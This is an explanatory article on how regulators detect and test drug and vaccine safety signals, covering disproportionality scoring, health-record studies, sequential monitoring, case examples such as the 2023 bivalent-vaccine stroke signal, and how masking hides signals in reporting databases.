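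Reviewers then judge the remaining flags by seriousness, novelty, the strength of the cases and plausibility. A potentially fatal event needs attention sooner than a mild one, but a milder event can still become a signal. In 2025, for example, PRAC examined nightmares as a possible side effect of the dementia drug galantamine.

A signal can be new even when the product information already lists the reaction, because a known reaction can become more severe or more frequent. For example, PRAC assessed a new aspect of clozapine's known risk of depleting white blood cells, which led to changes in the product information and a letter to health professionals.

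The strength of the cases depends on the details used to assess causality, so one report of a reaction that returned when the patient restarted the drug can be more informative than ten reports without dates.

Plausibility depends on what the drug does in the body and on whether similar drugs have the same effect. An unusual reaction is more believable if several related drugs seem to cause it. PRAC assessed skin reactions around tattoos for six related cancer drugs together and recommended updating their product information. The lack of a known mechanism is a weaker reason to close a case, because researchers may not have looked for one yet.

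EMA's figures for 2025 show how few of the possible problems it reviews reach PRAC:

| Result of EMA's review | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74.4% |
| Kept under monitoring | 99 | 8.2% |
| Still under review | 175 | 14.6% |
| Prioritised and assessed by PRAC | 33 | 2.7% |
| Total | 1,201 | 100% |

National regulators validated another 27 signals, which brought PRAC's total to 60. Of the 39 that PRAC had resolved by the end of the year, two-thirds led to a change in the product information.

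The 2.7% is not the positive predictive value of EMA's algorithm, because the 1,201 candidate pairs had already been selected for detailed review and only 68% of them came from screening EudraVigilance. Most of the others came from scientific literature. Closing a candidate also doesn't prove that the drug is harmless, since new reports can lead EMA to look at it again.

The number of EMA reviews has fallen every year since 2020, when there were 1,888. This could mean that EMA now dismisses weak candidates earlier or that it is examining fewer real problems, but the totals alone can't show which.

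### Dismissing flags with a decision tree

Reviewers spend much of their time looking for other explanations. With pelorine, the fictional migraine tablet, a reviewer had to notice that three of the patients with kidney stones were also taking topiramate. Use Case F in CIOMS's report describes an attempt to automate part of this work for galcanezumab, a real migraine drug. The original study, published by Al-Azzawi and colleagues in 2023, used FDA's public reports.

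The method has five steps:

1. Software chooses drugs to compare with galcanezumab. It uses a standard drug classification to find drugs with the same target, such as erenumab, and another database to find drugs with the same approved use but a different chemical class.
2. It calculates disproportionality for galcanezumab against each of these controls instead of the whole database.
3. A conditional inference tree then looks for other drugs that might explain each flag. This kind of decision tree divides reports into groups step by step, and splits a group only if a statistical test finds a significant difference. Here it looks for differences in how often other drugs appear in the reports.
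4. Researchers check whether the US labels of those other drugs list the event.
5. They remove the reports that contain such a drug and calculate disproportionality again. If the disproportion is gone, they dismiss the flag.

A flag's meaning depends on the control drug. If galcanezumab is compared with erenumab, which works in much the same way, a side effect that both drugs cause may not stand out. Comparing galcanezumab with topiramate can reveal such an effect while still accounting for migraine symptoms.

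The method dismissed 20% of the flags in the comparison with erenumab, 14.29% with topiramate and 13.33% with amitriptyline, another older drug. For the remaining flags, the researchers estimated that the method would reduce the galcanezumab cases needing manual review by 15%, 25% and 26% respectively. CIOMS reports the dismissed flags only as percentages, but the counts may be small, since 14.29% is one in seven and 13.33% is two in fifteen.

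These results estimate how much work the method might save but don't measure its accuracy. A patient who took galcanezumab and another drug known to cause the event could have been harmed by either drug or by the combination. Removing all such reports could therefore dismiss a real harm, especially if most patients take both drugs. Nobody has yet checked the dismissed flags against pairs in which the drug is known to cause, or not to cause, the event. Even if every dismissal were correct, removing 20% of the false flags would raise the positive predictive value in the illustrative calculation only from about 7% to 9%.

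CIOMS also points out that people still have to check the drug labels, and that the study didn't establish how many controls to use. The number matters because each additional control adds comparisons and flags. The automatic selection of controls had a reported success rate of 86%, but the whole method remains a proof of concept for one drug.

### Suicidal thoughts and GLP-1 medicines

GLP-1 receptor agonists are medicines for type 2 diabetes and obesity, and include Ozempic and Wegovy. In July 2023, PRAC began to review whether they cause suicidal thoughts or self-harm, after Iceland's medicines agency raised reports about patients taking semaglutide or liraglutide. EMA (2023) stated that authorities had found about 150 reports of possible cases, while patients had used the two medicines for more than 20 million patient-years. (One patient-year is one person taking a medicine for one year.)

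That comes to fewer than one report per 100,000 patient-years. This low rate could not settle the question, because many patients with suicidal thoughts never have a report filed about them. The reports also could not show whether the medicine or the patient's underlying condition caused the thoughts.

In late 2023, PRAC could not draw a conclusion from the initial evidence and sent the manufacturers more questions, according to BioSpace's *EMA Requests More Data from GLP-1 Drugmakers in Suicidal Ideation, Self-Harm Probe*. FDA had begun its own investigation in July 2023, and its preliminary review of clinical trials, published in January 2024, found no association. But the trials contained few cases, and FDA said it could not rule out a small risk, according to Deccan Herald (2026).

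In April 2024, PRAC concluded that the available evidence did not support a causal link and that the product information needed no change, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024). The committee considered trial data, post-approval reports and two studies of electronic health records, one of them by EMA. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA finds no link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal thoughts* (2024) reports that the UK's MHRA was still reviewing the question at that time and had received 28 relevant reports for semaglutide and 23 for liraglutide.

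Australia and the United States then changed their labels in opposite directions. On 1 December 2025, Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), aligned its warnings about suicidal thoughts across the GLP-1 receptor agonist class. It had received 72 reports of suicidal ideation by 23 September, according to Australian Pharmacist (2025). But the manufacturer Eli Lilly told the limbic (*TGA issues new safety alerts for GLP-1RA class*) that the TGA's own advisory committee had found insufficient evidence to support an association. Medicine Today's *GLP-1 receptor agonists* describes the change as awareness of a possible risk across the class, without implying that the drugs cause it.

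Six weeks later, on 13 January 2026, FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the corresponding warning from Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. The three weight-loss products had carried it since approval because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. GLP-1 products for diabetes had no such warning in the US. Both regulators therefore made their labels more consistent, TGA by extending the warning and FDA by removing it.

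The FDA based its decision on much more evidence than it had in 2024. It pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials, which included 107,910 patients, and found no increased risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, depression, anxiety or psychosis. A separate study of insurance claims from 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes found no more intentional self-harm than among users of another class of diabetes drug.

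This is strong evidence against a large effect, but FDA's announcement gives no confidence intervals, so it doesn't show how large an increase the analyses could have missed. The insurance study measured self-harm rather than suicidal thoughts, so the trials are more informative about the original concern. On this evidence, FDA's removal of the warning is easier to justify than TGA's extension of it, though TGA acted before FDA announced its results. FDA took two and a half years to investigate a concern raised by reports that probably reflected no harm from the drugs.

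### Formulaic studies of public reports

Free access to the FDA's reports has contributed to a surge of academic papers that follow much the same template. The researchers choose a drug, compare it with other drugs in the database, calculate four disproportionality scores and call an event a signal if it passes all four tests. The oritavancin study does this, as do *Post-marketing safety surveillance and signal characterization of the novel dissociative steroid Vamorolone* and *Comparison of safety of lecanemab and donanemab*.

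The scores in all four tests come from the same four counts, and most pairs that pass the strictest test, an EB05 above 2, will pass the others too. These papers still present using all four as a protection against false positives.

The comparison group is often a bigger problem. The study compares vamorolone, a steroid for the severe muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, with the entire database to maximise sensitivity. Problems caused by the disease can then look like side effects of the drug. Similarly, comparing the Alzheimer's drugs lecanemab and donanemab with all other drugs could make confusion look like a side effect. A comparison with other treatments for the same illness would be more informative.

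Differences in flags between drugs can also be misleading. *Safety analysis of Oseltamivir and Baloxavir Marboxil after market approval*, a study of two influenza drugs, sorts flagged events into those shared by both drugs and those specific to one. But if one drug has an EB05 of 2.1 for an event and the other has 1.9, only the first gets a flag, though the scores are almost the same. To claim a difference, researchers would need to compare the drugs directly.

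A careful database study can still identify an event that deserves investigation. But software can run the calculations for hundreds of events in minutes, while reading the underlying case reports takes much longer. A paper that reports only the calculations contains statistical flags, even if it calls them signals. Regulators may then have to sort these flags, because they also search the literature for possible problems.

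In 2024, Fusaroli and colleagues published READUS-PV, a reporting standard for disproportionality studies. Researchers who follow it explain why they did the study, how they prepared the data and chose the comparison, and what the results can and cannot establish. These details help editors and readers spot a weak design, but a paper can follow the standard and still use a poor comparison group.

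## How is a signal tested in health records?

Insurance claims and electronic records supply the denominator that case reports lack. For pelorine, the fictional migraine tablet, the insurance study that found 30 kidney stones a year per 10,000 patients, against 14 on a comparable drug, might have worked like this:

1. Find everyone who started pelorine, and everyone who started the comparable drug in the same period.
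2. Exclude people who had a kidney stone in the year before.
3. Match the two groups on age, sex, earlier illnesses and other medicines.
4. Count new stones from the first prescription until the patient stops the drug or leaves the insurer.
5. Divide each count by the total time that the group spent on its drug.

The total time is the denominator for the rate of stones. Using another migraine drug as the comparison reduces confounding by indication. The dates show that the stone came after the patient started the drug. They also let the analyst follow both groups from their first dose. This matters because people who have taken a drug for years are the ones who tolerated it.

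### Sentinel, the Vaccine Safety Datalink and DARWIN EU

Sentinel is FDA's system for studying medicines in routine health data, mostly insurance claims. A 2007 law required FDA to build a system covering at least 100 million patients, and after a pilot, FDA launched the full version in February 2016. Sentinel's data partners, such as insurers, each keep their own records. FDA sends them an analysis program, and they run it and return the results.

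In October 2025, the Sentinel Initiative (2025) counted 405.0 million patients with at least one day of both medical and drug coverage, of whom 138.7 million were still adding data. Someone who changes insurer may be counted twice. The database holds 1.5 billion person-years of data, or about 3.7 years per patient, so a cancer that takes ten years to develop will often appear after the patient has left the database. Only 83.3 million patients have at least one laboratory result.

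Even a database of this size can be too small for a new drug. If one in a thousand of the 138.7 million active members takes the drug, and the event normally affects one person in 100,000 a year, analysts would expect 1.4 cases a year even if the drug did no harm. If the drug doubled the risk, they would expect one or two more cases a year.

According to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*, more than 120 of its drug studies since 2016 have contributed to FDA "regulatory actions or discussion". It is unclear from this phrase how many of them changed a decision. At a meeting with industry in December 2025, FDA said that when Sentinel cannot answer a safety question, the cause is usually a limitation of claims data or a gap in methods. Linking claims to electronic health records could solve many of these problems. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)*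 (2024) describes a network that links the two and has a commercial part covering 21 million people.

FDA plans to replace the current system with Sentinel 3.0, which would put all the data on one central platform where FDA staff could analyse them directly, according to the minutes in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). Under FDA's *Draft Request for Proposal_Sentinel 3.0_Tiers 1-6*, one contractor would acquire the data and another would run the platform, which the government would own. Harvard Pilgrim Health Care is to keep running the current system until FDA awards the new contract. FDA's *Intent to Sole Source for Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026) set out a six-month term from 29 March 2026, with options up to 28 September 2027. The procurement site HigherGov lists the bridge contract at up to $31.65 million.

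The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) is smaller but has richer records. Its researchers can read the medical record behind a diagnosis code, which is hard to do with claims alone. CDC set up the VSD in 1990 with healthcare organisations that both insure and treat their members, and uses it to look for harms in near-real time. Of its 13 sites, 11 supply health records and two supply expertise. *2026 Updates on Vaccine Safety for Viral Illnesses* (Sundaram, 2026) puts the VSD's coverage at more than 12 million people a year, while *Reporting of Race and Ethnicity in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, 2011−2022* (Kurlandsky, Stein and colleagues) gives over 15 million members as of 2023.

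EMA set up its network, DARWIN EU, in 2022. According to EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making* (2026), it had grown to 40 data partners in 18 European countries by February 2026, covering more than 250 million patients. It has also added three US sources with nearly 230 million more. The median study uses six partners, so these totals overstate the data behind a typical study. The network has delivered about 110 studies, many of which describe how doctors use medicines or how common a disease is. In the latest year, only four of the studies that EMA ran for PRAC concerned safety signals.

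Patients on clozapine need regular blood tests because the drug can deplete their white blood cells. A recent DARWIN EU study of more than 40,000 new users in five databases found that this depletion was very rare and happened mostly in the first two months of treatment. PRAC used the result, with other evidence, to recommend less frequent tests, a change that case reports alone could not have justified.

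### Why repeated looks mislead

A safety system that tests its data every week is more likely to raise a false alarm than one that tests only once. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless vaccine, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Weekly tests of accumulating records are not independent, because each includes all the earlier data. With 20 evenly spaced tests, the chance of a false alarm is closer to 25%, which is still five times what the analyst intended.

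Sequential monitoring corrects for this by raising the threshold. A common method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test (maxSPRT), which the statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed for vaccine surveillance. For counts, it works as follows:

1. From background rates, analysts work out m, the number of events they would expect by now if the vaccine did nothing. They also count c, the number that have occurred.
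2. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by r, the count follows a Poisson distribution with mean rm. The likelihood of seeing c events, relative to the likelihood if r = 1, is e^((1 − r)m) × r^c.
3. Nobody knows r, so the method uses the value that makes this ratio largest, which is c/m. That is the "maximised" part.
4. Taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

LLR = m − c + c ln(c/m)

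If the observed count c is no greater than the expected count m, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is 0, because the test is only for increases. For 20 events observed against 10 expected, the LLR is 10 − 20 + 20 ln 2 = 3.86.

Each time analysts check the data, they compare the score with a single critical value that they set before monitoring begins. This value depends on how long they plan to monitor. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, it is about 3.63 if they will stop at 20 expected events and about 3.95 if they will continue to 100. A score of 3.86 is therefore a signal under the first plan but not under the second. Analysts have to choose the plan in advance because, if they chose the end date after seeing the data, they could decide whether a score like this counted as a signal.

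This protection can delay a signal. An analyst who planned a single test at 10 expected events would need 16 events to reach the 5% level, whereas the first sequential plan needs 20 at that point. However, the sequential test can stop much earlier if the harm is large.

The method only guards against false alarms caused by chance. If strokes rise in winter and the true expected number, m, is 14 instead of 10, the same 20 events score 1.13, which is too low to investigate. A strict threshold will still produce false alarms if the estimate of m is bad, and more data will make them look more convincing.

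### Scanning many diagnoses at once

Unlike MaxSPRT, which tests for an event named beforehand, tree-based scanning searches for harms that nobody has named. Diagnosis codes form a tree in which narrow codes branch from broader ones, so the software can test every code and every branch.

Suppose doctors record eight diagnoses of kidney stones among pelorine users, eight of stones in the ureter and eight of pain from a stone, when four of each were expected. Each code alone has an LLR of 1.55, but if all three belong to one branch, that branch has 24 diagnoses against 12 expected and an LLR of 4.64. The scan can therefore find a harm that doctors have recorded under several codes. Splitting a harm across codes also weakens disproportionality scores.

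Testing thousands of overlapping branches would normally produce many false signals. The software corrects for this by generating, say, 9,999 random data sets in which the drug has no effect. It scans every branch in each data set and records the highest score. If 99 of those scores equal or exceed the highest score in the real data, the p-value is (99 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 1%. This p-value already accounts for the number of branches searched.

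Screening produces a statistical flag. Analysts shouldn't confirm it in the same records, because the pattern that raised the flag will still be there. They need a different database or later data, and preferably a study design suited to the event.

### Self-controlled designs and negative controls

People who accept a vaccine differ from people who refuse it in ways that health records capture poorly, such as diet, income or how readily they see a doctor. A self-controlled design avoids this problem by comparing each person with themselves at another time. In a self-controlled case series, researchers study only people who had the adverse event and check whether it occurred more often in a risk window soon after the dose than in a control window.

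When the windows differ in length, analysts compare daily rates instead of raw counts. If 30 strokes occur in a 21-day risk window and 60 in a 48-day control window, the daily rates are 1.43 and 1.25, and their ratio is 1.14. Sex, genes and long-standing habits cancel out because they are the same for each person in both windows.

The design doesn't cancel out factors that change over weeks, such as a winter wave of infections that might fall mostly in one window. People also tend to postpone a vaccination when they feel ill, which can make the first days after vaccination look unusually safe. The design suits sudden events, such as strokes or seizures, far better than a cancer that develops over years.

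To detect remaining bias, researchers repeat the comparison with a negative control, an outcome that the drug can't plausibly cause. Suppose pelorine users have 20% more ingrown toenails than users of the comparison drug. They probably visit doctors more often, which would also lead to more kidney stone diagnoses. If the bias is the same for both conditions, correcting for it lowers the kidney stone ratio from 2.14 (30 to 14) to 1.79. Pelorine would then cause about 11 extra stones a year per 10,000 users instead of 16.

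Extra visits may affect diagnoses of ingrown toenails and stones differently, because a stone often sends people to hospital and an ingrown toenail rarely does. This is the main weakness of using ingrown toenails as a negative control. Several negative controls are better than one, and a spread of results around no effect is more reassuring than a single null result. The FDA has two projects on such methods under way in Sentinel, both due by 30 September 2027. In November 2025 it had no findings from them to share.

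### The stroke signal of January 2023

On 13 January 2023, CDC and FDA announced a possible problem with Pfizer-BioNTech's bivalent COVID-19 vaccine, a booster targeting both the original virus and the Omicron variant. Data from the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) had crossed a preset statistical threshold for ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, in people aged 65 and over. Vaccinated people seemed more likely to have a stroke in the first 21 days after the dose than in roughly the next three weeks. The same signal had not appeared for Moderna's bivalent vaccine.

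CNN reported that 130 of about 550,000 older recipients in the VSD had a stroke within three weeks of vaccination. That is an annual rate of about 0.4%, which is not unusual at that age. The signal came from comparing those three weeks with later weeks, so a chance shortage of strokes in the later weeks could have produced it as easily as an excess in the first three.

The agencies said that a true risk was very unlikely and recommended no change in vaccination. They pointed to five other sources:

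- a large study of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, which found no increase
- a preliminary study in the records of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which also found none
- VAERS, where reports of stroke had not risen
- Pfizer-BioNTech's own global safety database
- other countries, which had not seen the problem

Of these five apparent confirmations, the Medicare and veterans' studies deserve most of the weight because they could compare stroke rates. A lack of reports in VAERS or in a company's database was weak evidence, since strokes are common in old age and few doctors would think to report one that happened 15 days after a booster.

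Two weeks later, at a meeting of FDA's vaccine advisers, CDC said that flu vaccines given on the same day might have contributed. Many older people receive a high-dose flu vaccine or one with an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

Lu, Matuska and colleagues (2024) examined both questions in *Stroke Risk After COVID-19 Bivalent Vaccination Among US Older Adults*. They used a self-controlled case series of 11,001 Medicare patients who had a stroke, out of about 5.4 million who received either bivalent vaccine. They compared days 1–21 and days 22–42 after vaccination with days 43–90, separately for each brand and for four outcomes, including transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that clears by itself). The rate ratios ranged from 0.72 to 1.12, and none of the comparisons showed a significant increase.

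Some results in people who had a flu vaccine on the same day were less clean:

| Vaccines | Outcome and window | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Extra cases per 100,000 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech bivalent plus flu | Non-haemorrhagic stroke, days 22–42 | 1.20 (1.01–1.42) | 3.1 |
| Moderna bivalent plus flu | Transient ischaemic attack, days 1–21 | 1.35 (1.06–1.74) | 3.3 |
| Flu vaccine, regardless of COVID-19 vaccination | Non-haemorrhagic stroke, days 22–42 | 1.09 (1.02–1.17) | 1.7 |

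The first two results come from 16 comparisons (two brands, four outcomes and two time windows), some of which overlap. Chance alone might make about one of the 16 statistically significant, in either direction. The two results also differ in outcome and timing, and neither matches the original signal, which was for stroke in the first 21 days after Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine. The flu vaccine result is harder to dismiss as noise because it is based on more than 21,000 strokes. If it is real, it means one extra stroke in about 60,000 doses, which should be weighed against the strokes that influenza itself can trigger.

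A French study by Jabagi and colleagues, *Stroke, Myocardial Infarction, and Pulmonary Embolism after Bivalent Booster* (2023), compared the bivalent booster with the older single-strain booster in people aged 50 and over. The hazard ratio for ischaemic stroke was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.58 to 1.27). This is evidence against a risk specific to the bivalent booster, but the comparison could not detect a risk common to both.

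So the original signal was probably false. I still think the VSD worked correctly in raising it, because its signals are meant to prompt these checks.

### AI that reads clinical notes

All these methods depend on counting the right events, and a diagnosis code is often wrong. In *Improving Methods of Identifying Anaphylaxis for Medical Product Safety Surveillance Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning* (2023), Carrell and colleagues had people read the records of 516 patients with a code for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Only about 65% had actually had anaphylaxis. Adding information from the written notes helped a model tell the true cases from the rest. At the setting the researchers chose, 79% of the cases the model accepted were real, and it found 66% of all the real cases. At a second healthcare organisation, 78% of the cases it accepted were real, but it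 found only 56% of all the real cases.

More recent work uses large language models. In the 2026 study of skin reactions to cancer immunotherapy, reviewers who searched notes with a model's help were faster and more accurate. FDA told companies in November 2025 that Sentinel 3.0 would add laboratory data and the narrative text of electronic records, which would give such models far more text to search.

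The effect of the software's errors on a safety study depends on both their number and where they fall, as with coding errors in case reports. A study might include 100,000 people on a drug, with 40 true cases, and 100,000 on a comparator, with 20.

| What the software does | Cases on the drug | Cases on the comparator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 40 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Misses 30% of cases in both groups | 28 | 14 | 2.00 |
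| Finds every case but adds 100 false ones to each group | 140 | 120 | 1.17 |
| Finds 90% of cases on the drug and 70% on the comparator | 36 | 14 | 2.57 |

Missing the same share of cases in each group leaves the risk ratio unchanged but reduces the excess from 20 cases to 14. For a rare event, false cases are a much bigger problem than missed ones. Misclassifying one healthy patient in a thousand adds 100 false cases to each group, which nearly hides a doubled risk.

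The last row describes an error that could easily arise with a language model. A doctor who has heard about a suspected side effect may write about it at length when the patient takes that drug. The model can then find those cases more easily, or use the drug's name in the note as a clue. If the drug were harmless and each group had 20 true cases, the same detection rates would give 18 detected cases against 14, a ratio of 1.29. Differences between hospitals can cause a similar error. If one drug were used mainly at the first of Carrell and colleagues' organisations and the other mainly at the second, the detection rates of 66% and 56% would produce a ratio of about 1.18 with no real difference in risk.

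Researchers can check for this by hiding the drug's name and having people read a sample of notes from each group. The sample has to include patients the software rejected, because researchers can't estimate how many cases it missed by reading only the notes of those it accepted.

### How long an answer takes

A DARWIN EU study takes a median of 4.8 months from approval of its protocol to results. Standard analyses take 4.6 months and complex ones 5.5. These figures exclude the time spent framing the question, checking that the data can answer it and writing the protocol. EMA acknowledges that regulators want results in weeks, which is impossible while scientific boards at each institution must approve a study before the data can be used. Eight partners now give blanket approval in advance, but EMA expects little further gain in speed.

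In EMA's survey of people who had requested studies, about 30% of the 27 who replied said the results supported a formal regulatory decision. Late results and data that were not detailed enough for the question were two of the main reasons the figure was not higher.

The stroke signal illustrates how widely the time needed to test a signal can vary. The agencies could cite a Medicare analysis on the day of the announcement because monitoring of the bivalent vaccine was already under way in Medicare data. The full study that examined flu vaccines appeared in March 2024, 14 months after the announcement, when the bivalent vaccine was no longer in use in the United States.

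Missing data cause further delay. Sentinel's partners update their records at different times, and in October 2025 its figures for 2024, and possibly 2023, were still incomplete. Finished studies can also go unpublished. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports that FDA blocked publication of publicly funded studies that had analysed millions of patient records and supported the safety of COVID-19 and shingles vaccines.

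If PRAC approved a DARWIN EU protocol in mid-January, it could expect the results in early June. Doctors would keep prescribing the medicine in the meantime, and the committee would have to decide what to tell them.

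## Why are real harms missed?

A study of health records starts only after somebody suspects a harm, and many real harms never reach that stage. Sometimes nobody connects the event with the product. In other cases the reports arrive, but a calculation or a filter hides them.

### Under-reporting

Patients and clinicians report only some of the reactions they see, and the reporting system can discourage them from reporting. In The BMJ's *Is the US's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System broken?*, one patient describes a cumbersome online form that times out. He learnt that VAERS had requested his medical records, then heard nothing for a year.

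Suppose a new drug causes 40 cases of a rare reaction, and each case has a 10% chance of being reported. The regulator will receive four reports on average, and the chance of at least five, EMA's usual minimum for a flag, is 37%. If the reporting rate were 20%, that chance would be 92%. A modest change in how often doctors report can therefore determine whether the algorithm flags a rare reaction.

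Reporting rates also differ between events. A doctor whose patient loses large areas of skin a week after starting a tablet will probably suspect the tablet. The doctor is less likely to suspect a drug when a 70-year-old has a heart attack, because there are plenty of other explanations.

### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Merck launched rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx, in 1999. It withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004 because rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The decisive evidence came from trials. In one published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had about five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. A later trial ruled out that explanation by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo. There were about 15 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 1,000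 patients a year on rofecoxib, compared with about 8 on placebo.

A doctor with 50 such patients on rofecoxib would see one of these events about every 16 months, instead of every two and a half years. Nobody could notice that difference within a single practice, and each case would look like ordinary heart disease in an older patient.

The harm is hardly easier to detect nationally. At the trial's rates, a million users would have about 15,000 events a year, 7,000 of them caused by the drug. If doctors reported 1% of the events, the regulator would receive 150 reports and could not tell which ones described a harm from the drug. By contrast, a liver reaction that affects one user in 10,000 and almost never occurs without the drug would harm far fewer people, about 100, but would be much easier to find. If doctors reported 30% of those cases, the regulator would have 30 reports, nearly all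 of them describing harm the drug had caused.

Health records are better suited to detecting common events, and the rofecoxib affair was one reason for the 2007 law that led to Sentinel. But trial evidence of the risk had existed since 2000, four years before the withdrawal, so the delay was due to slow action as well as poor detection.

### Long delays and small groups

When a harm appears years after someone takes a drug, patients and doctors are less likely to connect the two. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed a vaginal cancer 15 to 20 years later. Doctors in Boston identified the link in 1971 from only eight patients, because this cancer was almost unknown in young women. If the drug had caused a common cancer of old age, eight cases would not have stood out.

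An average across all users can also hide a harm to a few of them. Suppose a drug multiplies the risk of an event by five in the 5% of users with a certain gene variant and has no effect on anyone else. The average risk rises by only 20% (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2). Analysing the 5% separately would reveal the fivefold increase, but that requires knowing who has the variant, and many reports lack even the patient's age.

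Heart inflammation (myocarditis) after mRNA COVID-19 vaccination is an example of a harm concentrated in one group. It is rare but occurs at elevated rates in teenage boys and young men (Undark, 2025). Combining them with millions of older recipients in one calculation dilutes the effect.

### Reports that software discards

Several programs may now handle a report before anyone counts it. Suppose that intake, coding and duplicate removal each preserve 95% of genuine reports and make their errors independently. About 86% of genuine reports then get through all three steps, but a drug and event pair with exactly five genuine reports keeps all five only 46% of the time (0.95^15). If a pair needs at least five reports to be flagged, this one would be missed more than half the time.

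A missed report may also be the most important one, such as a report of a reaction that returned when the patient restarted the drug. A program that ranks reports by their similarity to past signals could still put it near the bottom because it is short or describes the reaction in unfamiliar words. Agencies can estimate how many such reports they miss only by auditing what the software discards.

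### How one product masks another

Masking can hide a harm even when doctors report it well and the software handles every report correctly. Suppose a database holds a million reports, with 400,000 each for products A and B and 200,000 for all other products combined. A certain event appears in 2% of the reports for A, 2% of those for B, and 0.5% of the rest.

| Comparison group for A | Reports | Reports of the event | Share | A's proportional reporting ratio |
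|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and all other products | 600,000 | 9,000 | 1.5% | 2%/1.5% = 1.33 |
| All other products, without B | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 2%/0.5% = 4.0 |

The event makes up four times as large a share of A's reports as of reports about products other than A and B, but including B's reports in the comparison group hides most of the difference. A's reports hide B's disproportion in the same way. If both products cause the event, an analyst who checks them one at a time may dismiss both.

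Another weakness of scores that compare observed with expected counts is that the expected count includes the product's own reports. In the full database, 1.7% of reports mention the event, so A's expected count is 6,800. Its observed count is 8,000, a ratio of only 1.18. Removing B raises the ratio to only 1.33, because A still accounts for two-thirds of the remaining reports.

If a product accounts for a share p of all reports, its ratio of observed to expected reports of an event cannot exceed 1/p, even if every report of the event concerns that product. The maximum is 100 for a product with 1% of all reports and 2 for a product with half of them.

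### Remedies for masking

The simplest remedy is to exclude B and calculate again. The analyst has to know which product to exclude, although software can try removing each large product in turn. Excluding too many products can create false signals, because if an analyst removes every product with many reports of the event, almost anything left will look disproportionate.

Another remedy is stratifying, or calculating expected counts separately within groups, such as age bands, and adding them up. This prevents a vaccine for the elderly from being flagged merely because old people have more strokes. Stratifying reduces masking only if each group contains enough reports about other products. If one product dominates a particular year, stratifying by year makes the masking worse.

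The most elaborate remedy is the regression-adjusted gamma-Poisson shrinker. In outline, it works like this:

1. For each event, a regression estimates how much each product, and characteristics such as age and sex, change the chance that a report mentions the event.
2. For every report about A, the software calculates what that chance would be if A had no effect.
3. It adds up these chances to get A's expected count.
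4. It then applies shrinkage to the ratio of observed to expected, much as the older method does.

In the example, the regression would attribute a fourfold increase over a baseline of 0.5% to each of A and B. A's expected count would be 400,000 × 0.5% = 2,000 and its ratio would be 4.0, without anyone having to suspect B. But the baseline still comes from the 200,000 reports about other products, so the adjusted score can also be misleading if those products go to different kinds of patients or doctors report them differently.

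### US monitoring of COVID-19 vaccines

Reports about COVID-19 vaccines dominated VAERS in 2021. FDA screened the database with the older shrinkage method, adjusting for sex, age and the year each report arrived. It raised an alert when the EB05, a conservative lower bound on the score, was at least 2.

William DuMouchel, the Oracle statistician who invented that method, tested it on reports from 2021. In an email dated 10 April 2021, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has since released, he told colleagues that COVID-19 vaccines accounted for 33,929 of the 34,256 reports from that year in his analysis. For the vaccines as a group, the ratio therefore could not exceed 34,256/33,929, or about 1.01, and his scores for 2021 were almost exactly 1. Adding reports from 2019 and 2020 made little difference as long as he stratified by year, because 2021 outweighed the other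 years.

The ceiling is higher for a single manufacturer's vaccine. But if one vaccine accounted for half of a year's reports, its ratio for that year could not exceed 2. The lower bound of its score would then almost certainly not reach FDA's threshold, however strong the association.

According to *Opening Statement of Chairman Ron Johnson* (Johnson, 2026), Ana Szarfman had already warned Peter Marks, then head of FDA's biologics centre, and his staff about the problem on 1 March 2021. Szarfman was an FDA medical officer who had helped develop the agency's data mining. On 26 March she sent senior officials an analysis by DuMouchel with "49 examples of extreme masking". It included about 25 pairs that newly crossed the statistical threshold, including those for sudden cardiac death, Bell's palsy (a facial paralysis) and pulmonary infarction.

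On 12 April, a member of FDA's vaccine safety staff asked Szarfman whether the problem affected the results they were receiving. She replied the next day that it did. Two weeks later, the same colleague declined to work with her on the new method, citing more urgent work and a lack of expertise in statistical development.

Szarfman and DuMouchel later published their case with colleagues in *Signaling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events* (2022), in the journal Drug Safety. The paper tracked how scores for five recognised side effects and two possible ones changed over time under three common methods and the regression-based one. Masking could delay or prevent flags under the common methods, and the regression-based method partly corrected this. Masking was rare among all possible pairs but roughly eight times more likely with COVID-19 vaccines than with others, according to a passage quoted in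 Montana Medical Freedom Alliance's *FAILURE TO DISCLOSE*. The method's inventor was one of the researchers, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, but the arithmetic of masking does not depend on their judgement.

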